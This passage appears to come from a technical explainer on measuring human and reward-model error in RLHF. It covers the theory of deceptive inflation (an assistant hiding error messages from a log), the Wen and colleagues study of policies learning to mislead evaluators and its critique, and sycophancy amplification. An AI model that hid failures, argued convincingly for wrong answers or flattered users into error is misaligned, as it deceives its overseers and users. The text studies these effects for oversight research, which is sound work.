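Giving labelers the full material closes 10 of the 15 points, so most of the human gap comes from missing information. More time seems to help a little, but the standard error for the difference between two conditions is about 3.3 points, so neither the effect of time nor the remaining 2-point gap is distinguishable from zero. If the win rate had stayed near 70% in all four conditions, the labelers would have been judging badly despite having everything they needed, and they would need training or replacement.

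Each judge should see different pairs in each condition, assigned at random, because people remember their earlier answers. The instructions should be the same in every condition, because Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. If judges given the full log are also told to check it for failures, a change in their scores could come from the reminder as well as the log. The researcher should also attach the same kind of material to baseline pairs, so that its presence doesn't reveal which outputs are under suspicion.

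### What happens when evaluators see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* provides a theory of missing information. An AI assistant installs software by running commands, and the evaluator sees only the log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never appear there. When the log is clean, the evaluator has to guess what happened. The theory represents this guess as a belief $B$, which assigns a probability to every course of events $s'$ that might lie behind the observation $o$. The apparent value of what really happened, $s$, is the average of the true values $G$ under that belief:

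$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\,G(s')$$

If the same events always produce the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant. It predicts the evaluators perfectly, so it has no error, but the policy still learns to make things look good.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and evaluators who see a clean log think there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded. A clean log then has an apparent value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A failure with visible errors is rated −1, but a failure with hidden errors is rated 0.6, which is 1.6 too high. A real success with a clean log is also rated 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. The policy can recover most of that 0.4 by printing pages of output that prove the installation worked. If the clutter lowers the value to the user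 by 0.1, the true and apparent values are both 0.9. Training then rewards the cluttered success more than the plain one, even though the user is worse off.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* calls these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and defines both by comparison with the optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the policy more than they would the optimal one, and it looks better to them than the optimal one would. In overjustification, they underestimate the policy less than they would the optimal one, but it achieves less than the optimal one would. The paper proves that a policy with the highest possible apparent value either is optimal or shows at least one of the two failures. Scott Emmons, one of its authors, gave everyday examples in a podcast interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child told to clean the house can sweep dirt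 under the couch (deceptive inflation) or keep carrying the broom past the parents while they are trying to watch television (overjustification).

Both failures can arise through trial and error, without any intention to deceive. The evaluator's belief doesn't have to be reasonable either. In the interview with Filan, Emmons considered a robot that only opens the refrigerator and a person who concludes from this that it has cleaned the whole house. If that conclusion earned the robot approval, training would teach it to open refrigerators. The formula treats mistakes caused by missing information and mistakes caused by poor judgment the same way, so the theory alone can't tell them apart. The experiment with extra material can, because a sensible judge who sees everything that happened no longer has to guess.

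Labelers' reasonable beliefs can also go out of date. For example, 80% of clean logs might have meant success before training, but that share falls as the policy learns to hide failures. According to the theory, the policy's apparent and true values are equal on average in the special case where evaluators know exactly how it behaves and reason perfectly. Telling labelers how often recent clean logs concealed a failure would bring them closer to that case, and it takes less work than showing them every log.

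### When experts err or disagree

The gold labels also come from people, so they can be wrong. Researchers in the 2020 study agreed with each other 73% of the time on pairs of ordinary summaries. Under the simple labeling model used earlier, this implies that each researcher matched the group's consensus about 84% of the time. If about 16% of the gold labels were wrong at random, a policy that truly won 70% of pairs would show a false human gap of about 6 points.

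That distortion matters, but it is smaller than the 15 points in the worked example, and discussion can reduce it. If the researchers' 95% agreement after discussion meant that each was right 97% of the time, the false gap would shrink to about 1 point. The 97% probably overstates their accuracy, since people also defer to one another in discussion. A better procedure is to have each expert write down a choice and a reason before the discussion, and to keep the original choices so that someone can check how many changed.

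Experts may also disagree because they want different things, which is harder to deal with than random error. Discussion then produces a compromise, which shouldn't be treated as the correct answer. Ziegler and colleagues describe this difficulty with summaries, where each option is flawed in its own way and the judge has to weigh accuracy against coverage. They suggest asking people to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, since two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that both problems are real. A researcher can likewise measure the human gap on factual errors alone, leaving out questions of taste. For tasks where the people affected disagree about what is good, Stiennon and colleagues say that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard, and that members of the affected groups should help define good behavior. There may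 then be several human gaps, one for each group's standard.

### Whether bias can be told from preference

A deeper objection is that no evidence about people's choices can show that they were mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behavior as the result of a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, $p(R)$, not $R$ or $p$ separately.

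Labelers who keep choosing a fluent summary with a false claim over a plainer, correct one may value accuracy and be fooled by fluency, or they may value fluency and be choosing well. They may even dislike fluency and reliably pick what they like least. All three explanations fit the labels exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behavior, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns rewards into choices. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

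When several theories of what people want fit their choices equally well, picking the simplest, as scientists usually do, favors the wrong ones. The theory that people want exactly what they choose is very short, while a realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both the wants and the planner, the process that turns wants into choices, yields a theory about as simple as the original, in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want.

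The objection applies to the human gap and to the experiment with extra material. When labelers change their minds after seeing the full log, someone could insist that they prefer one output when the log is hidden and another when it is visible, and that they were right both times. The objection doesn't apply to the reward-model gap, because that gap is defined by what labelers choose, whatever their reasons.

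Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's irrationality all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A researcher needs to make such assumptions explicit. In the case of the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, almost everybody accepts the assumption that a judgment made with more relevant information counts for more. People disagree more about whether a longer summary is better, so a human gap there partly reflects the researcher's taste. Asking labelers beforehand what they want from a summary gives some protection, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of questions can change people's answers about their own values.

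### Outputs that no expert can judge

For some outputs, such as a very long proof or a plan whose effects take years, no expert can supply a gold label. Planted flaws can still test labelers if someone can insert a definite error, because nobody then has to judge the rest of the output. If labelers rarely catch the planted errors, that is good evidence that their approval means little. A high detection rate is weaker evidence that their approval is reliable, since the policy's own errors may be subtler.

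Giving labelers extra material and time also works without gold labels. If their approval of the optimized policy falls from 70% to 57% as they learn more, the human gap is probably at least 13 points, assuming better-informed judgments are closer to the truth. If approval stays at 70%, the gap may still not be zero, because the information that would change their minds may be something nobody has.

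A developer can also run a trial on easier tasks with known answers, using judges who find those tasks as hard as experts find the real ones. The trial measures how far such judges can be misled, but the developer can only guess whether the result applies to experts on the real tasks.

Stiennon and colleagues suggest training AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work. This only helps if the assistant detects what the policy conceals, so assisted judges also need testing with planted flaws. *When Your AIs Deceive You* considers another approach, in which the developer infers what evaluators want while accounting for what they couldn't see. If the developer knows exactly how evaluators form beliefs, the evaluators' feedback is sometimes enough to recover their true values up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several sets of values fit the feedback equally well, and a policy trained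 on the wrong set can perform arbitrarily badly.

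## The disputed evidence that training teaches models to mislead evaluators

Reading questions and programming problems have known answers, so researchers can use them to check whether training makes people worse at judging a model's outputs. Wen and colleagues did this in the 2024 study whose programming result appeared earlier, which was published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They concluded that a standard RLHF pipeline had taught models to convince people of wrong answers. Three researchers who inspected the code objected that serious faults in the training may explain much of the result. These critics disputed the explanation of why the policy had learned to fool the evaluators, but not the measurements of the evaluators.

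### The tasks, the rewards and the judges

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a public dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The programming problems came from the APPS dataset, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average.

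They trained three policies, each on a different reward.

| Policy | What gave the reward | Human data behind the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | A reward model trained to judge answers and arguments | 8,525 examples, with judgments from people who had no time limit |
| Questions, general reward | A reward model trained on general preferences | 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts |
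| Programs | A rule that checked the two easiest tests | None |

Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged the answers to the reading questions. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had used a trial round to drop people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably better than average.

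The freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of a typical passage at 250 words a minute. The students had ten minutes per program and could write their own test cases. No evaluator knew which policy had produced an output or saw the same question twice. The freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them an incentive to be accurate.

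### How much worse the evaluators became

The error rate is the share of outputs that the evaluators misjudged, whether by accepting wrong ones or rejecting correct ones. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct. (The paper's formulas for both use the training reward, which must be a mistake for the human rating.) Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on problems that the starting model and the trained policy both got wrong. On a question with two options, both had therefore argued for the same wrong answer, and only their arguments differed.

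| Policy | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose for any of the three, so the human gap grew in all of them.

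A rise in false positives could just mean that people had become more generous towards everything. The error rates help to rule this out for the reading questions, where the policies were right about half the time. Let $T$ be the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, and $e$ their error rate. If half of the answers are correct, then

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}F + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-T) \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad T - F = 1 - 2e$$

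Before training with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted correct answers about 14 points more often than wrong ones. After training, they accepted correct answers 17 points less often than wrong ones, which is worse than chance. With the general reward, the difference shrank from 18 points to about 4. If evaluators had only become more lenient, both acceptance rates, $T$ and $F$, would have risen together and the difference would have stayed about the same.

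Each false-positive rate rests on about 100 problems, so the difference between the rates before and after training has a standard error of roughly 7 points if the judgments are independent. Rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore hard to attribute to chance, but their exact sizes are much less certain. The same starting model scored 41.0% in one row of the table and 46.7% in another.

Wen and colleagues checked two other explanations: that a few gullible evaluators produced the averages, and that evaluators tried less hard on the trained policy's outputs. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs. Only ten people judged programs, and that result just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions whether or not the policy had been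 trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540).

### What fooled them

One question was whether the Belphins, who rule Earth in one of the stories, were robots or an alien race. The starting model and the trained policy both wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. An evaluator who read the starting model's argument noticed that the quotation did not support it. The trained policy chose more convincing quotations, and an evaluator wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". Some of the starting model's other arguments were easy to reject because they switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained policy kept to one answer.

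Many of the trained policy's faulty programs passed all of the simple tests that evaluators wrote, whereas the starting model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. Training also made the faulty programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. It removed some of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

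For the programs, though not the questions, the false-positive rate would also rise if training made the faulty programs less faulty, because it treats a program that fails one test the same as one that fails them all. The published examples are mixed. In one, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full tests and fooled the evaluator, while the starting model's passed 58.3% and did not. In another, the trained policy's program again passed 26.8%, but the starting model's passed none. Average pass rates for the faulty programs would show how much of the 18-point rise came from those programs being less faulty.

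### The control trained on the correct reward

If the flawed reward taught the policy to mislead, a policy trained on a correct reward should mislead less. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding answers only if they were right and programs only if they passed every test. They had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original 250 problems. This time correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

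This comparison is fair for programs, because both rewards came from running tests and differed only in the number of tests. People judging the control's programs became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

The control is weaker for reading questions. The correct reward depended only on which option the policy picked, so the policy was not rewarded for improving its arguments. Its arguments stayed unconvincing, and many evaluators answered that they were unsure. The control therefore removed both the flaw in the reward and the reward for arguing well. A reward that required both a correct answer and a good argument might have produced a policy that was right more often and very persuasive when wrong.

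### The critique of December 2025

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted their critique, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, on December 1, 2025, and a slightly reworded version appeared as an ICLR blog post in 2026. The work grew out of Fluri's 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They had wanted to build on the original study and started by rerunning its code.

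Their reruns produced a policy that gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A policy like that argues for whichever option has its usual letter, regardless of the question.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information in two places. During training, both reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could judge whether an argument sounded good but not whether it was accurate. The policy did receive the story, but the code cut it off after at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened story was still enough to determine the answer, and it judged that it was not in about 86–88% of cases. That estimate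 depends on one model's reading, though GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

A policy given only part of the story can rarely work out the right answer, and a reward model given none of it can't recognize the right answer. The policy can still earn more reward by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues regard both omissions as bugs that a developer would try to remove, and they point out that the original paper doesn't mention either. A table in its appendix correctly leaves the story out of the reward models' inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, so readers couldn't have learned from the table what each model received.

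If the control used the same shortened stories, as seems likely, its rise in correctness means that the policy could still learn something about right answers, perhaps from how the options were worded. The critics' claim that the policy "can't learn to be right" is then slightly too strong, although these reward models gave it little incentive to learn this.

### What the rerun established

Chandna and colleagues retrained the policy with the general reward, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2, which the original study used, can take in only 4,096 tokens, too few for this setup, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts. They defined "reward hacking" as reward rising during training while accuracy falls.

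| Access to the story | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for the reward model, the opening for the policy | Original | About 50% | Yes |
| None for the reward model, the opening for the policy | New | Near chance | No |
| Full story for both | New | 72% | No |

In the last row, training raised accuracy by 23 points, from a starting point of 49%. An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, but 36% is worse than guessing between two options, so that count may treat unfinished responses as wrong. The improvement is good evidence that a policy with adequate information can learn to answer correctly under RLHF, and that the original set-up had prevented this.

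The middle row shows the ablation, in which the critics removed the story again but kept their other changes, to see whether the reward hacking would return. Accuracy dropped to near chance, but the hacking did not return. So the missing text explains why the policy failed to learn the task, but has not been shown to explain the hacking. The critics write in their summary that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information, which their own ablation contradicts. Something else in the new set-up, either the model or the prompts, was enough to stop the hacking.

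The new prompts are a plausible candidate because they changed more than the wording. The original policy gave its answer and then argued for it, while the new one had to reason before answering. The new prompts also describe an automatic check that marks quotations as verified if they match the story exactly, and they tell the reward model to distrust the rest. If that check stayed on during the ablation, the reward model could penalize invented quotations without access to the story. The hurried evaluators in the original study had no such tool. The critics did not test the model and the prompts separately because each run took eight high-end processors about three days and they could do only one run at a time.

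Chandna and colleagues reply that the original result looks fragile whichever change was responsible. If switching to a newer model removed the hacking, the finding may not carry over to other models. If modest prompt changes removed it, the finding may not hold in a slightly more realistic set-up. This is a fair argument against generalizing from the study, but by making it they give up the claim to have found the cause.

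The critics' definition of hacking could also miss cases where accuracy is already near chance and has little room to fall. A policy could keep guessing, argue more and more convincingly, and earn a rising reward without ever meeting the definition. Wen and colleagues reported something close to this, with approval rising while correctness hardly changed. Only human evaluators could have detected this behavior in the ablation, and the critics did not repeat the human part of the study. They also did not retrain the policy with the task-specific reward, but they expect the same faults to matter there because that reward model was also trained and used without the story.

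They did not retrain the programming policy either. They found that the code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense code that is hard to read. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the programming result. If the control ran under the same limits, it supports their doubt, because the limits alone did not produce programs that misled people to the same extent.

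### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues answered in a statement published with the December 2025 version of the critique. They describe the flaws in the reward models as deliberate. They say they withheld the article from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article against every argument. They also say they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. As for the shortened stories, they say common training software truncates text in the same way, and many companies, unlike the largest laboratories, may lack the computing power to avoid it.

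The first part of this defense has some merit. Real labelers often can't see everything that bears on an output, like the evaluators with a single view of the robot hand, and it is worth studying what happens then. But a reward model without the story poorly approximates the people in this study. The evaluators had three minutes with the passage, while the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. According to the critics, those people did not have the whole story either, but they had help that the reward model lacked, such as debates between opposing sides and a tool that verified quotations.

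Shortening the policy's copy of the story is harder to defend on these grounds. A hurried judge is a reason to limit the reward model's input, but not to withhold text the policy has to answer questions about.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Wen and colleagues claimed to study behavior that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted their work with earlier studies in which researchers designed flawed rewards. In the reply they call the study a "model organism", a system built deliberately to show a problem so that researchers can examine it. A model organism can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in ordinary training, which was the more surprising half of the original claim.

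"Unintended" in this dispute means unintended by the developers. The study has one indirect result on the separate question of whether the policy itself represented its answers as false. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had been almost perfect at detecting when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to write faulty code. On the RLHF-trained policy, the probe did little better than guessing. They concluded that methods tested on planted deception may miss deception that training produces by accident. A simpler possibility is that the sabotaged model had an internal signal for sabotage, while the RLHF-trained policy had no internal signal that its output was wrong.

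### Evidence from elsewhere

The critics, Chandna and colleagues, accept that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial systems. But those systems learned from their users' reactions, and the critics doubt that this study shows much about training on the judgments of hired annotators.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent in a test based on a marketplace: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. This makes it less likely that the combination of higher approval and worse honesty comes only from one faulty code base. The paper did not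 measure whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it isn't a replication. It also doesn't establish why the misleading language was rewarded, since a reward model could have learned to favor it from labelers or come to overrate it on its own.

### Whose error supplied the reward

The human study is solid evidence that the outputs misled experienced evaluators. The evaluators were paid for accuracy and didn't know the source of the outputs, yet they accepted more wrong ones from the model after its training than before. Bugs in the training code don't change this result, because they affected how the model learned to write the outputs, not how people judged them.

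The origin of the behavior differs among the three policies, and the study establishes it only for programs. The reward there came from the two-test rule, not from labelers, so better-trained labelers would have made no difference. The control showed that more tests fixed the reward.

The general reward model was trained on labels from Chatbot Arena users who compared answers to their own prompts, not arguments about a story they hadn't read. Wen and colleagues applied it to outputs far from its training data and withheld the text needed to check them. Reward-model error is therefore plausible but unproven, because the same users might also have preferred the persuasive arguments if they had judged them without the story. In that case, the reward model predicted human preferences correctly, and both its scores and the users' judgments would have been wrong because the story was missing.

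The task-specific reward is closer to a test of human misjudgment, since people had judged arguments of the same kind. But if the critics' account of the earlier work is right, those people could see which quotations were genuine and the reward model could not. An argument with an invented quotation might therefore have put the labelers off but still earned a high score from the reward model.

A new panel could separate these explanations for either reward model. Its members would compare the trained policy's arguments with the starting model's, seeing only the question, the options and the argument, as the reward model did. A large reward-model gap would mean that the reward model overrated arguments that people with the same information can see through, while a small gap would mean that the error came from judging without the story. At three minutes per argument, judging 250 pairs would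 take about 25 hours, a sixth of the 150 hours the original human study took.

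## Tracing a behavior back to the training labels

The origin of the misleading arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment stayed unclear because nobody compared what the labelers preferred with what the reward models had learned to reward. A developer worried about a specific behavior can make that comparison by measuring how strongly labelers favored the behavior, how strongly the reward model favors it, and how often the policy shows it. The best-studied such behavior is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with their views even when those views are wrong.

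### Three measurements of one behavior

The developer first takes the training comparisons in which only one of the two responses agrees with the user, and counts how often labelers chose that response. If they chose it 55% of the time, the odds are 55 to 45, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 0.20. A reward model that faithfully reproduces these labels therefore adds about 0.20 to a response's score for agreeing with the user. Log-odds and reward scores share a scale because, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, reward learning amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features.

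To measure the bonus the reward model gives for agreeing with the user, the developer needs matched pairs of responses that differ only in whether they agree. An average score gap of 0.60 on such pairs would predict that labelers choose the agreeing version 65% of the time. If labelers actually choose it less often, the reward model is exaggerating their preference.

Finally, the developer counts how often the policy agrees with users, and how often the starting model does on the same prompts.

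| Training labels | Reward model on matched pairs | Policy against starting model | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Favors the behavior | More frequent | Reward-model error |
| Favor the behavior | Favors it about as much | More frequent | The preference is human. Gold labels must show whether it is a mistake or a legitimate taste. |
| Favor it slightly | Favors it strongly | More frequent | The reward model exaggerates a human preference |
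| No preference | No preference | Equally frequent | The starting model already behaved this way |

Small preferences take many comparisons to detect. Near an even split, the standard error of the log-odds is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.20 for 100 pairs and 0.05 for 1,600. A 55-to-45 preference has log-odds of about 0.20, so 100 pairs can't reliably distinguish it from no preference.

### How a slight preference becomes a common behavior

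A developer who finds flattery in 86% of replies may conclude that the reward model is broken, since labelers surely don't like flattery that much. But a faithful reward model can produce this rate from a 55-to-45 preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to the training objective. With $\beta$ as the KL coefficient (they use the letter for its inverse), the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty is:

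$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a behavior affects the score only by adding $b$, its odds at the optimum are $e^{b/\beta}$ times its odds in the starting model. With $b = 0.20$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that factor is $e^4$, or about 55. A behavior that appears in 10% of the starting model's outputs has odds of 1 to 9, so its odds at the optimum are about 6 to 1, and it appears in about 86% of outputs.

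| Labelers choose the behavior | KL coefficient | Starting rate | Rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 10% | 86% |
| 52% | 0.05 | 10% | 36% |
| 58% | 0.05 | 10% | 99% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 10% | 45% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1% | 36% |

The first three rows show why the policy's rate is poor evidence about the reward model. With 400 labeled pairs, the true preference behind a measured 55% could easily be 52% or 58%, so a faithful reward model could produce almost any rate between 36% and 99%. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Moving one behavior from 10% to 86% requires a KL divergence of only 1.6, and Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy, trained with the same coefficient, ended at 14.

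The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the labelers' preference exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the bonus is the same for every response. Real training uses limited data and usually stops short of the optimum. If the bonus varies between responses, the direction of the effect can change. Suppose that, for one prompt, nine in ten agreeing responses are harmless and one in ten is dangerous. Labelers choose a harmless one over a correction 60% of the time, but a dangerous one only 2% of the time. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly below zero. Light optimization would therefore make agreement a little rarer, while strong optimization would make it much more common by concentrating on the harmless responses.

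Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to endorse the user's error in 64 responses and to correct it in another 64. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models scored the endorsements higher on average. Best-of-n selection then made agreement with the user more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, even though the researchers had measured the score gaps on a different model's responses.

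They interpret their analysis as suggesting that sycophancy reflects people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling. The theory assumes a reward model that has learned people's preferences from unlimited data, so it can't establish this. The experiment can't either, because nobody compared the reward models' scores with labelers' choices on the same responses, so some of the 30–40% could be reward-model error.

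### What labelers and a reward model preferred in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined the labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the workers' choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

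Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the strongest effects were about the size of the 55-to-45 example. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because the regression's prior pulls every estimate toward zero.

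Sharma and colleagues then studied the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. The reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They measured, among other things, how often a model repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. Best-of-n selection with this reward model made this less frequent, while reinforcement learning made it more frequent. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, but the contrast is another reason not to infer a reward model's preferences from a policy's behavior.

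A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive response higher 45% of the time.

The 95% does not establish reward-model error, because crowdworkers never judged those pairs. The pairs were also badly matched. Each false response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model, while the correction was a human-written statement without details. Labelers might have preferred the more detailed false response too.

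Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of a false response and an explained correction. They tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So for the hardest misconceptions, some of the reward model's mistakes are probably ones that people make too.

### Separating deserved agreement from mistakes

Users are often right, so people may have good reason to prefer a response that agrees with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorted labeled comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader, which matched human judgments on about 92% of test items, rated how far each response endorsed the claim. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable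 one.

| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Only the last column is evidence of human misjudgment, and the datasets disagree there. HH-RLHF labelers strongly prefer agreement when it is deserved but only weakly when it isn't, so a reward model trained on their labels ought to learn the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it may instead learn a general link between agreement and reward. If it then gave agreement with false moral claims the same bonus as agreement with valid factual ones, that would be reward-model error, even though labelers favored agreement overall. The developer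 should therefore run the label test and the matched-pair test separately on prompts where the user is wrong.

Flattery is harder to classify than agreement with a false claim, because whether a reply should be warm is not a factual question. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. People seeking advice may reasonably want some sympathy. Gold labels for such replies need a stated standard, such as whether the advice also mentions the user's own part in a quarrel, and the human gap will depend on the standard chosen.

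### How correlated features and unmatched pairs mislead

Ordinary training pairs differ in many ways, so counting labelers' choices can suggest a preference they don't have. Suppose labelers don't care about agreement but choose the more detailed response 70% of the time, and the agreeing response is the more detailed one in 75% of pairs. They will then choose the agreeing response 60% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3$). A regression that includes detail removes this false preference, but only if the developer thought to measure detail. Preferences for longer responses cause the same problem.

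Regression has trouble separating the effects of two features that nearly coincide. Sharma and colleagues had separate features for matching views the user stated and matching views the user only implied. The two estimates interfered with each other, so the researchers reported the combined effect.

Matched pairs avoid both problems if the rewrite changes only the feature being tested, but rewrites usually change other things too. For example, a language model asked to make a response more flattering may also fix its grammar. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting each response to add the feature, rewriting the result to remove it, and comparing the two rewrites, so that both contain the rewriter's usual side effects. *RATE* found that naive comparisons of unmatched responses can be substantially biased. A developer still has to read the pairs and make a subjective judgment about whether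 the rewrites isolate the feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) used this method to compare people with four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset. They made 100 pairs for each of five features, and three people judged each pair.

Jargon gave the clearest result. In the training data, when only one response contained jargon, labelers chose it 54.4% of the time. On matched pairs, a panel of people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. That difference of 27 points is about four times its standard error. The reward models probably learned to reward jargon itself because, in ordinary responses, it tends to accompany real expertise, which people like. The panel consisted of online workers in the United States and Britain, not the people who labeled the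 training data, who may have liked jargon more.

For flattery, the reward models favored the flattering version about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority of the panel on about 40% of the pairs. The panel seems to have had no shared opinion about mild flattery. After Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties, 74.1% of votes on the flattery pairs matched the majority, and three people flipping coins would produce 75%. Any reward model, however good, will disagree with coin flips half the time, so the 40% is not evidence of reward-model error, although the researchers count it as miscalibration.

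AI models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses such a judge in place of labelers could therefore introduce a preference that the labelers don't have.

### What the starting model already did

People often attribute behavior to preference training when it arose earlier. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate example responses, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

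Comparing percentages can make the later stage look less important than it was. On one benchmark of political and philosophical opinions, the model Tülu 3 agreed with the user 72.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 84.8% after it and 92.0% after preference training. The first increase is larger in percentage points, but each stage roughly doubled the odds of agreement. The amplification formula uses odds, so a developer should compare odds too, especially when the starting rate is high.

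These models learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the results don't carry over exactly to PPO. The evidence on earlier training stages is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on general text, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models at that stage.

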